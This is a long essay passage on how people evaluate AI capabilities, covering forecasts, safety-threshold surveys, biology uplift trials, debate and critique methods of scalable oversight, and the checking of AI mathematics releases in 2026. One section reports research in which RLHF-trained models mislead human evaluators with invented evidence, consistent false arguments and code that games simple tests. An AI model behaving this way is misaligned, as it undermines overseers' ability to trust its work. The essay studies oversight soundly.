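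A problem's difficulty for people is also an unreliable guide to its difficulty for a model. The essay on FrontierMath gives an example from a Hungarian school competition. Contestants had to decide whether a grasshopper could jump around the positive whole numbers, landing on each exactly once, so that the lengths of its jumps also included every positive whole number exactly once. Five pupils aged about 14 or 15 solved it, while o3-mini repeatedly gave the wrong answer. A mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath replied that the question was easy and that he had written training material on the standard method for it. He took the model's failure as a sign of how hard it is to predict which problems even an existing model will solve.

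A forecast about next year's models also depends on how they will be trained, which is outside number theory. In their interviews with Epoch AI, the mathematicians discussed how little training material exists for specialised fields and how rarely people publish failed attempts. They suggested recording the work of human mathematicians or generating data with proof checkers. None of them mentioned using reinforcement learning to improve a model's chains of reasoning, the method behind o1, so Epoch AI added it. He now lists reinforcement learning with checkable rewards among the main reasons for the progress of 2025 and 2026.

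In the same interviews, Borcherds recalled strong chess players telling him, twenty or thirty years earlier, that computers would never understand certain things about the game and would soon reach a limit. He therefore gave little weight to similar claims that mathematicians made about their own field.

One of the better forecasts came from the AI researcher Christian Szegedy, who predicted in 2020 that computers would overtake people at proving theorems by 2030, since they had done so at chess in the 1990s and at Go in the 2010s. According to Yang-Hui He, mathematicians took this as a joke because it extrapolated from two data points, but it now looks conservative. Its success is weak evidence for the method, because a forecast based on so little data could easily have been wrong by decades.

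The Forecasting Research Institute regularly collects predictions from a panel of AI experts. In 2026, it found that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. Some of the experts may still have forecast accurately. The finding also concerns benchmarks, so it does not show that the same experts underestimate other things, such as AI's effect on employment.

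Some forecasts overestimated the pace of progress. The essay on FrontierMath describes how Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, reacted when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored 25% on the benchmark. Glazer was shocked and expected o3 to "crush the IMO", the International Mathematical Olympiad, and easily win gold. A few months later the essayist could not get o3-mini, which had a similar FrontierMath score, to solve a single recent olympiad problem, and he thought it was doing worse than he had in ninth grade. He had tested a different model from the one Glazer meant, through the ordinary chat interface, and Glazer replied that OpenAI had given its models far more time to reason. Even so, the essay offers a plausible explanation, that proving an answer, as the olympiad requires, takes different skills from finding one.

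Another model soon did what Glazer had predicted. OpenAI achieved a gold-level olympiad result in July 2025, though with an experimental system. Glazer had assumed that a high score on one test implied more about another than it did. Other experts had expected the score to rise more slowly. Yang-Hui He arguably makes Glazer's kind of mistake when he concludes from the Tier 4 results that AI can now solve a generic, well-defined research problem 90% of the time. In the same month, Astra solved 2 of the 68 open problems in Bloom's selection.

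### Staff surveys in safety decisions

For its safety decisions, Anthropic has asked its employees for a judgement that is partly a forecast. Its safety policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic used to rule out this ability by checking that a model scored below fixed limits on automated tests. That became difficult in November 2025 with Claude Opus 4.5, which had roughly reached the limits.

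Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5, its report on the new model's abilities and risks, cites a survey of 18 employees who were especially heavy users of Claude Code, the company's programming tool. None of them believed the model could completely replace a junior researcher. Anthropic combined this answer with the test results and its general impressions of how the model handled long, complicated tasks.

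The survey carried more weight in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the automated tests. Anthropic said its decision now rested mainly on the opinions of 16 employees. It asked them whether better scaffolding and tools could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, and reported that none thought so. Some had initially given more favourable answers, but Anthropic talked to them again and found that they had been thinking of an easier threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection.

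These employees were well placed to judge because they used the model every day and knew what a junior researcher at Anthropic does, which an outside mathematician or benchmark designer would not. But they worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and heavy users are not a random sample of the staff. Even with a random sample, zero positive answers out of 16 would be compatible with up to about 17% of all employees answering yes, at the usual 95% confidence level.

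Follow-up interviews can clear up misunderstandings, since people can interpret a phrase like "drop-in replacement" differently. But they bias the result if the company interviews only the people who gave an inconvenient answer. Someone who said no may have had too demanding a threshold in mind, and a follow-up interview might have changed that answer too. It would be fairer to interview everyone, or to have someone outside the company do it, and to publish the answers from before and after the interviews.

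The question's three-month limit makes the answers forecasts, but they are hard to check. If the model has not replaced a researcher after three months, it may have been incapable of the job, or nobody may have built the necessary tools. Employees' impressions of their own productivity would not reliably show which explanation is right, because developers can misjudge how much AI speeds them up.

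In September 2026 Anthropic published an index that measures something similar. It estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision, and puts it at less than 1% in February and 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make these ratings. An AI grader can review far more work than 16 employees can remember, and can repeat the review every month with the same instructions, so the index can show gradual change, whereas the survey gives only a yes or a no.

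Claude is rating Claude's work, so it might give too much credit or mistake a confident message in a work log for leadership. If Anthropic also changed the rating model between February and August, some of the increase could come from the new rater. People could check the ratings by classifying a random sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

The index is also consistent with the survey, because a model could lead a quarter of all tasks without being able to do any one person's whole job. A junior researcher's job, for example, includes noticing that a project is going wrong and knowing whom to ask. For a safety decision, the rise over six months may be more informative than the 26%, if the method stayed the same.

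### Specialists' ratings in biology and a randomised trial

System cards also report specialists' judgements of whether a model could help someone misuse biology. Typically, experts question the model at length and rate how accurate its answers are and how much they would help. The developer considers these ratings together with automated tests and makes the final decision itself. In June 2026, for example, Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 without its safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Experts who agree on how helpful a model is may still disagree about whether it crosses such a threshold.

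Developers can also use uplift studies, some of which are randomised trials. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have access to either language models and the internet or the internet alone. The main outcome was whether a participant completed a whole set of laboratory tasks. About 5% did so with the models and about 7% without them, but the difference was not significant.

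So few people finished in either group that the trial could have detected only a very large effect on the main outcome, which means this result does not prove the models were useless. The group with access to the models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though not significantly.

The ratings and the trial can differ without either being wrong. An expert knows what to ask and notices when an answer is incomplete, so a rating tends to reflect how much the model can help a skilled user. A novice may ask the wrong question, misunderstand a correct answer or lack the manual skill to follow it. Expert raters have to guess how often that will happen, and after twenty years in a laboratory they may no longer remember what beginners find difficult.

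The trial's second group also shows how far people get without the model, whereas a specialist may be impressed by a good answer that a novice could have found with a search engine. The two kinds of evidence often concern different people. Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5 was about well-resourced groups, while Hong and colleagues tested individual beginners.

The models also differ, since participants in the trial used systems from mid-2025, about a year older than Mythos 5. Such a trial takes months to prepare, run and analyse, while specialists can rate a new model before its release. A developer deciding whether to release a model will therefore usually have ratings of that model and, at best, a trial of an earlier one.

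## Whether people can judge work they could not produce

All the methods described so far depend on specialists who can recognise a mistake. A referee has to notice when a proof is missing a step, and whoever writes a benchmark problem has to know the answer. In 2025 Chip Huyen, who has taught machine learning at Stanford, published an article in the magazine ACM Queue about what to do when a model is better at a task than the person judging it. Huyen compares this to a student marking the teacher's solution.

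She recalls the joke that followed Tao's verdict on o1, that "we'll have no one qualified to evaluate future models". Huyen doesn't endorse it, and spends most of the article on ways to evaluate such models anyway. But the joke contains a serious argument:

1. Judging an answer requires the skill to find its errors, and only someone who could have produced a good answer has that skill.
2. AI models are approaching the level of the best specialists.
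3. Soon, therefore, nobody will be qualified to judge them.

Good evidence supports the second premise, at least on some tasks. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the mathematician Hugo Duminil-Copin said in an interview published in December 2025 that AI was useful mainly for writing and transcription. In August 2026 he reported that the leading models surpassed him on some tasks. A 2026 forum post, *What AI scores (while we can still keep score)*, lists two systems that earned full marks at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad under the same official grading as the human contestants.

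*Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) describes models that outperform experts at some tasks but also make mistakes that mathematicians learn to avoid early in their training, such as claiming that all odd numbers are prime. A person can catch an error like that without being able to match the model's best work.

The argument therefore depends mostly on its first premise. Judges clearly need to be able to find errors, but it is much less clear that finding them takes as much skill as producing the answer.

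### When checking is easier than finding

Checking that 8,051 equals 83 × 97 takes one multiplication, but finding those factors by dividing by 2, 3, 5 and so on means failing with 22 prime numbers before reaching 83. Live Science's *'Proof by intimidation'* explains that the P versus NP problem is, in essence, whether problems whose solutions are easy to check are also easy to solve. Most computer scientists believe that, in general, they are not.

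Some research results are easy to check too. The forum post gives the example of a recent disproof of the Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is that if a transformation is defined by polynomials, and a quantity called its Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, then another polynomial transformation reverses it. A counterexample may be extremely hard to find, but a student with algebra software can check one by computing the determinant and confirming that the transformation sends two different points to the same place, which means that nothing can reverse it.

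The post discusses a proposal to use such problems to test for superhuman intelligence. An AI system would pass if it could write questions that human experts cannot answer, even with their usual tools, but whose answers are easy to verify once revealed. Commenters pointed out that such questions can be too easy to write. A hash function, for example, scrambles data in a way that nobody can practically reverse. Anyone can scramble a secret phrase, publish the result and challenge others to recover the phrase. The phrase is easy to verify once revealed, but setting the challenge doesn't require cleverness. A quick check can therefore establish that an answer is right without showing how much ability it took.

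A long proof in ordinary language has no such quick check. When Andrew Wiles presented his proof of Fermat's last theorem in Cambridge in 1993, the audience applauded and newspapers announced the result. A reviewer later found a serious flaw, which took Wiles another year to fix. This is a counterexample to the first premise, because the reviewer found the flaw without having proved the theorem, which nobody had managed in 350 years. But the reviewer was an expert, and finding the flaw took much closer reading than a lecture allows.

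Rejecting a proof is also easier than accepting it, because a critic has to find only one error rather than be sure of every step. Klowden and Tao recall that in 2011 the mathematician Edward Nelson claimed to have shown that the Peano axioms, the standard axioms for whole numbers, contradict one another. This would have overturned much of mathematics, but Nelson withdrew the claim after a critic identified one subtle flaw.

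According to Klowden and Tao, papers in some fields now routinely exceed a hundred pages, and referees do not always check them line by line unless the result is very important. A computer can do this checking if someone translates the proof into Lean, and He describes trust in mathematics as moving from the referee to Lean. This removes the risk of missed errors in the translated proof, but it does not settle whether the result was worth proving.

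The first premise looks most plausible when people judge importance. People who understand a new definition may need years of work to find out whether it is useful, and no single step can settle the question. Huyen similarly observes that in chess it is easier to see who won a game than to judge the strength of one move. A weak player may mistake a grandmaster's best move for a blunder.

### Ranking players stronger than the observer

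The result of a chess game can nevertheless tell a weak player a great deal. Chess federations rate players with a system devised by the physicist Arpad Elo, which uses only results. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's, the formula for that player's expected score is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, so *E* = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The stronger player should score about 91 points in 100 games.

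After each game, the player's rating changes by *K*(*S* − *E*), where *S* is the actual result, *E* is the expected result and *K* is a constant, often 20. With *K* at 20, a player rated 400 points above an opponent gains about 2 points for a win and loses about 18 for a defeat. Ratings that start out wrong therefore become more accurate as results accumulate. The formula uses only the difference between ratings, so it works the same way for 3,600 against 3,200 as for 1,400 against 1,000. A beginner who can recognise checkmate can therefore use game results to rank two chess programs that would both beat any human.

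Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, ranks language models in a similar way, using votes from users who see answers from two models and pick the better one. Huyen thinks such comparisons may still work when people can no longer give an answer a concrete score. She cites Meta's Llama 2 developers, who reported that people could still give valuable feedback by comparing two pieces of writing that even the best human annotators could not have produced. She also argues that comparisons cannot saturate as long as stronger models keep appearing.

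Elo ratings based on people's votes between models' answers saturate at the limit of the voters' ability to judge, because the voters decide which model wins, as the rules do in chess. Suppose one model's answer is always better, but voters notice this only one time in five and guess otherwise. The better model will win 20% of the votes plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60% in total. By Elo's formula, this corresponds to a gap of only about 70 points. If the voters noticed nothing, the gap would be zero, however large the real difference.

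Huyen warns against settling questions of fact by preference. She imagines a model offering a user two answers, yes and no, when asked whether phone radiation is linked to brain tumours. The user's choice may give no indication of which is correct. Someone who asks a mathematical question because they don't know the answer has the same problem when choosing between two answers from the model.

People can sometimes estimate how often a model is right without knowing any of the right answers. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) does this with labels that only identify a wrong answer. A heart specialist, for example, may be able to rule out a heart condition without knowing what the patient has. If each question has four possible answers and an expert rules out one of the three wrong ones at random, the expert has a one-in-three chance of ruling out the model's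 answer when it is wrong. If this happens on 10% of questions, the model must be wrong on about 30% and right on about 70%.

The method depends on which wrong answers the experts rule out. If they only rule out obviously silly ones, a good model will rarely choose those, and the calculation will overestimate its accuracy. The method also estimates average accuracy over many questions, so it can't show whether one patient's diagnosis is correct.

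### How a novice can choose between experts

Long before language models existed, people had to rely on experts they could not check. In a 2001 paper, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He discussed five kinds of evidence: the two experts' arguments, the opinions of other experts, the two experts' credentials and other assessments of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records.

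A novice usually can't follow experts' arguments, but can watch how well each expert handles objections. Goldman thought this test was unreliable for people, since a practised debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are. It is even less reliable for language models, because a model can reply fluently to any objection, whether or not the objection is correct.

Specialists use a similar cue in their own field. Klowden and Tao describe a "smell" that gives experienced mathematicians a first impression of a proof before they check its steps. A good proof makes clear which part is difficult, which is new and which is routine. A small mistake is also more likely to be repairable if the proof has a clear strategy. This first impression used to be fairly reliable because people who lacked good mathematical judgement usually also made visible mistakes in presentation.

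Tao made the same point to Live Science in 2026. He said a terrible mathematician would also be a terrible mathematical writer and would emphasise the wrong things, "but AI has broken that signal". Writing well and reasoning well used to depend on much the same training. A language model learns to produce text that resembles correct proofs, so it can get the style right even when the argument fails. First Proof's referees met this problem in solutions that explained trivial steps at length and passed over the hard ones.

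The errors are also unfamiliar. In 2025, Tao said that errors in AI proofs were often subtle but looked "really stupid" once he had spotted them, and that no human would have made them (reported in The Decoder's *Math genius Terence Tao says that AI still can't "smell" bad math*). Experienced referees look first where people tend to go wrong, so they may check a step less closely if it is so simple that no competent author would get it wrong.

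Goldman argued that agreement among experts counts for little if they have not reached their opinions independently. A thousand followers who believe whatever their guru says add nothing to the guru's own word. Ten copies of one model are rather like those followers. Models from different companies are somewhat more independent, but they were trained on much of the same text and may share its mistakes.

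A novice who relies on credentials still depends on the competence of whoever gave them. For a model, those credentials are benchmark scores and the published opinions of specialists. Interests are easier for a novice to assess. The company that sells a model gains from a good impression of it, and anyone can take that into account without understanding the model's mathematics.

A track record is still the most useful evidence for judging work that one could not produce. In Goldman's example, someone who can't follow an astronomer's calculations can still check a predicted solar eclipse by looking at the sky at the predicted time. Similarly, a user can see whether a program runs or whether an experiment gives the result that a model predicted. The record is less useful when developers replace a model every few months, and success in one kind of task may not carry over to another. It also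 has to consist of checked results. A trial with programmers showed that users' impressions of how well a tool has served them are not a substitute.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied 16 programmers working on large open-source projects. The programmers had contributed to their project for five years on average. They listed real tasks they wanted to do and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They completed 246 tasks, which took about two hours each.

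| Source of the estimate | Effect of AI on the time needed |
|---|---|
| 34 experts in economics, forecast | 39% less |
| 54 experts in machine learning, forecast | 38% less |
| The developers, before the tasks | 24% less |
| The developers, after the study | 20% less |
| Measured | 19% more |

For a task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI, the developers believed afterwards that they had needed 80 minutes, but they had needed 119. Using the tools for months had barely changed their opinion of them. The confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 2% to 39% more time, so the slowdown might have been tiny, but they would still have been wrong to believe they had saved 20%.

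The developers' forecasts correlated fairly well with the actual times, at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it, so they had a good idea of which tasks would take longer. But nobody did the same task both with and without AI, and a developer who has just finished a task with AI can only guess how long it would have taken without it. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which is easy to mistake for working faster.

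Screen recordings show that, with AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. This suggests that they could often tell when a piece of code was not good enough, even though they misjudged the tool's overall effect. Tao's statement in March 2026 that models now save more time than they waste is also a judgement about overall effect. It may be right, but his experience with the models does not guarantee it.

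Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to all programming. The developers knew their projects very well, which left less for an AI tool to contribute. The projects also had high standards and averaged more than a million lines of code. An AI tool might save a lot of time for someone starting a small program in an unfamiliar language.

A follow-up with newer tools began in August 2025. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time needed by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part in the first study and 4% for the 47 new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true reductions are probably larger.

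Its reason is that many people no longer wanted to work without AI. Some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back certain tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore missed the tasks AI would have helped with most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to persuade people to do tedious work.

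The follow-up doesn't show that the developers of 2025 were right after all, because both the tools and the tasks had changed. But it does show that the more convinced people are that a tool helps them, the less willing they are to work without it for a comparison, which makes such beliefs hard to check.

People can judge their own speed correctly and still miss the problems their work creates for others. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, describes data that the company Faros AI collected from 22,000 developers. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. This was not a randomised trial, so AI may not be the only cause.

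### Wrong answers that win approval

METR's developers had no reason to suspect that anyone had optimised the tool's answers to pass their review. But AI developers commonly train language models on human approval, using a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training makes the first model produce answers with high predicted ratings. If the raters tend to miss certain errors, the training can reward answers that contain them.

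Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two kinds of task in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long text was correct. They could see the text, a model's answer and the model's argument for that answer. In the other, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote. Neither group knew whether the work came from the model before or after RLHF.

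For the questions, the training signal came from either ratings from the same kind of task or general preferences from users of Chatbot Arena. For the programs, the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests, because the students usually relied on two or three simple tests of their own. The table shows how often evaluators accepted wrong work as right.

| Task and training signal | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
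|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings from the same kind of task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general user preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the training, the models' answers were correct hardly more often, but people approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones (558 seconds instead of 540), so they had not become careless.

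The training had removed many of the obvious errors that people usually look for first. Wrong answers about the texts came with more convincing invented evidence, such as made-up statistics, and with consistent arguments, whereas the earlier model had sometimes begun by defending one answer and finished by defending the other. Wrong programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on their tests, which the programs often passed.

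A later check considerably weakened this evidence, which had looked strong, that ordinary training makes models better at misleading people. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found what they consider major bugs. In the task with long texts, the model that gave the rewards never saw the text, so it could reward correct answers only by accident. The model being trained saw only the beginning of the text. About 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question, according to an estimate made with GPT-4o, so a persuasive guess was often the best the model could produce.

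Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three settings, general user preferences. They supplied the full texts, used a newer model and had it reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during the training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. They did not rerun the other two settings or the part with human evaluators. They do not dispute the general worry, and they say that training on users' feedback has already led to misleading behaviour in real products.

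The evaluators' mistakes are still evidence about people, regardless of what produced the answers. The same people, with the same time and text, missed more errors when the wrong answers were consistent and supported by plausible details. It is unclear how often normal training leads to such answers. The results are also weak evidence about specialists with plenty of time, since Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators a few minutes, while First Proof gave its referees two days.

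### Debate, critiques and evidence

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems that may outperform people at most of the relevant skills. One proposed solution is debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person, or a weaker model, decides between them. If one debater makes a false claim, the other has a reason to point it out. The judge then only has to assess the disputed claim, which should be easier than finding it. Debate depends on false claims being harder to defend than to refute.

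In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate and related methods with 507 non-experts. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic passenger flight, and each offered one true and one false statement. About half the participants began with a false general belief about the topic, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed.

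Participants chose between two statements, one true and one false, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison group, participants instead questioned a single copy, which argued for either the true statement or the false one.

Reading a debate raised the share of correct choices from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant improvement. With the single adviser, the share went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which is no real change. Reading an adviser who argues unopposed for one side is quite close to what people ordinarily do when they ask a chatbot a question and read its explanation.

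A score of 57.6% is not far above the 50% that guessing would give. The percentages fit a group of 92 people, which has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so the final score alone doesn't prove that the judges did better than guessing. There is clearer evidence that debate corrected some of the false beliefs people started with. Group decisions were more accurate. When the researchers combined participants' answers and gave more weight to confident ones, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the question after reading the debate brought no further improvement.

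People's confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. In the combined sample of people who had read debates, 61.3% of all answers were correct, compared with 75% of those given with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100. Only about a quarter of the answers were that confident, so a developer who accepted only those would have more reliable judgements but would leave most questions undecided.

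Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. When the researchers gave the models no particular beliefs to start with, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although this might have been chance. Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5%. These models had known many of the answers before the debate, so a good argument for the false statement could lower their accuracy more than it could for someone who was guessing.

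Panels of AI judges also showed why agreement among copies of a model is weak evidence. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct view during discussion 16.5% of the time, but switched from a wrong view to the correct one only 8.6% of the time. In panels that mixed different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so minority judges were more likely to correct a wrong view than to give up a correct one. This fits Goldman's point about independence, though the researchers had assigned these beliefs to the models.

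The debates were short and concerned facts the researchers could look up, so they don't show that debate would help a judge with a hundred-page proof in which every disputed step leads to another technical argument. Carro and colleagues also note that earlier experiments often gave the debaters access to a text the judge could not see. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge for an answer without a debate.

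A simpler aid is a critique, in which an AI assistant tells the human judge what seems to be wrong with a piece of work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, studied a similar aid for checking factual claims. The assistant improved people's accuracy, but they relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, explanation and confidence. They were better at deciding when to trust it if it showed only search results and evidence.

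For a referee, this would mean asking the assistant for the page where a theorem appears, or for a counterexample to a lemma, before asking whether the proof is correct. The referee can check either one without trusting the assistant. Jain and colleagues also got better results by combining human and AI ratings based on the AI's confidence than by using either alone.

These aids are still largely experimental. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited settings but no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight methods in production.

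### What a referee's approval is worth

A small drop in a judge's ability to spot errors can have a large effect when most submissions are wrong. Suppose a journal receives 1,000 proofs and 10% are right. Its referees pass 95% of the right proofs and 10% of the wrong ones. They pass 95 right proofs and 90 wrong ones, so only about 51% of the proofs they pass are right.

Now suppose that the wrong proofs become more convincing, and the referees pass 30% of them. They still pass 95 right proofs, but also 270 wrong ones. Only about 26% of the proofs they pass are now right, half the earlier share, even though they are no worse at recognising right proofs. A rate of 30% is plausible for a quick check, since the students in the experiment by Wen and colleagues passed about that share of wrong programs even before the extra training.

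In general, if a share *b* of the submissions is right, and referees pass a share *t* of the right ones and *f* of the wrong ones, the share of passed work that is right is

*bt* / (*bt* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The result depends heavily on *b*, the quality of the work submitted. If half of the 1,000 proofs were right and the referees still passed 30% of the wrong ones, they would pass 475 right proofs and 150 wrong ones. About 76% of the passed proofs would then be right. Better models could therefore make a referee's approval more trustworthy even if the referee got no better at judging proofs. But the errors that remain in a better model's work may also be harder to find, which would raise *f*.

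A second referee can help. In the case where only 10% of the proofs are right and each referee passes 30% of the wrong ones, the second would read the 365 proofs that the first passed. About 90 right proofs and 81 wrong ones would get past both, raising the share of right ones to 53%. This assumes that the two referees make mistakes independently. If both accept the same fluent but faulty proofs, the second reading will remove almost none of the errors.

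## Checking AI mathematics in autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, AI companies published mathematics faster than specialists could read it, and it became unrealistic to find even one referee for every proof. Between 8 September and 20 November, OpenAI and a mathematician at Anthropic announced results on some of the best-known problems in mathematics. Several of these results concern the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The announcements differed considerably in what they gave others to check.

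| Date | Claim | Material released | Outside checks and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 September | Navier–Stokes equations can break down | 166-page paper, Lean proof | Mathematicians believe it is correct; paper and Lean proof differ |
| 6 October | Results on 372 problems | 722 manuscripts, about 42% with complete Lean proofs | Three withdrawn and 14 revised within days |
| 26 October | Kakeya conjecture holds in every dimension | The model's output | Open to experts; no confirmation by early November |
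| 26 October | Exponential Time Hypothesis is false | The model's output | Open to experts; no confirmation by early November |
| 26 October | Yang–Mills theory exists | None; OpenAI is withholding a 1,147-page proof | Five physicists are examining it |
| 20 November | Riemann hypothesis is true | 17 million lines of Lean, four-page note | Lean specialists certified it on 21 November; the Clay Institute still listed it as unsolved on 22 November |

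### The Navier–Stokes paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down had been an open question for about 90 years. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that such a flow can develop a singularity, or "blow up", in finite time. An internal model produced the proof, which OpenAI published both as a paper and in Lean. A Quanta Magazine headline presented the problem as solved that same day (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

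Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but had learned very little from it. James Maynard of Oxford, a Fields medallist, said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said that "the paper is not written for humans" and would need serious rewriting before it could help the field.

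Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that they accused OpenAI of accessing their data and using their ideas, and that OpenAI denied it. Checking the proof can't settle this dispute, although the outcome affects how much credit the model deserves.

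Twenty-five Fields medallists published a statement on 11 September about "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. Ten days later, OpenAI announced an independent advisory group whose members included Martin Hairer of First Proof. The group would help review and publish new results but, as NPR reports, would have no say in how fast OpenAI pursued them.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

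The October release was much larger. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372 of them, or 9%. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 (about 234, or 6% of all the problems the model tried) and solutions to special cases of another 27%. On average, each result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

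OpenAI disclosed how many problems the model attempted, which few individual reports do, but not which ones it failed to solve. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said the company should publish those too. Other mathematicians doubted that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, which were very specific or went against what experts believed. According to Infobae, they suspected that the model had posed them itself. If so, the 9% success rate is hard to interpret, because the model may have favoured questions it could answer.

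OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts less than 24 hours after publishing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A sign error had invalidated a central argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised another 14 manuscripts, repairing proofs, correcting claims and stating assumptions more clearly. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

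Three out of 722 is 0.4%, but this counts only the errors that someone found, so it is not an error rate. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean specialist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof. The abstracts filled a guide of about 40 pages, and Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut said that just going through them was overwhelming.

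Refereeing OpenAI's manuscripts properly would take far more people than First Proof's second batch, for which thirty specialists spent two days checking 39 short solutions. About 400 of the manuscripts came without any Lean code. Writing two reports on each of these at the same pace would take roughly 300 specialists two days, even if every manuscript were as short as the First Proof solutions. One of the manuscripts, on whether an algorithm can decide which equations have solutions in fractions, is 62 pages long.

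That manuscript also depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either result when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers had an independent 95% chance of being right, the chance that all three are right would be about 86%. A referee who checks only the 62 pages can approve a proof that later fails because one of the other results is wrong.

The blog thezvi argues that the model must be good at verifying its own work, since many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and had found few. This argument was weak in the first week, when hardly anyone had had time to read a long proof. It was somewhat stronger by late November, when the number of withdrawals was still three. But Infobae mentions papers that OpenAI corrected after errors had invalidated their conclusions. Sutherland expected some of the proofs without Lean code to contain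 errors, possibly serious ones, but thought most of the results would turn out to be right or fixable.

A random sample would measure the error rate better than waiting for complaints. Referees could randomly choose forty of the manuscripts that lack Lean code, about as many as First Proof graded in June, and check them completely. If four were wrong, the estimated error rate would be about 10%, give or take nine percentage points. That estimate would be imprecise, but it wouldn't depend on which manuscripts people happened to read.

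Opinions of the writing varied as much as opinions of the release. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile noticed that the papers he looked at cited other people's work better than before. Michael Douglas of Harvard thought the day had begun a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. These verdicts don't necessarily conflict, because a badly written paper can contain an important theorem, and each person had presumably read only a small part of the release.

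Alex Townsend of Cornell University said OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. Specialists would then have started with a smaller set of results that were much less likely to be wrong.

### Three claims on 26 October

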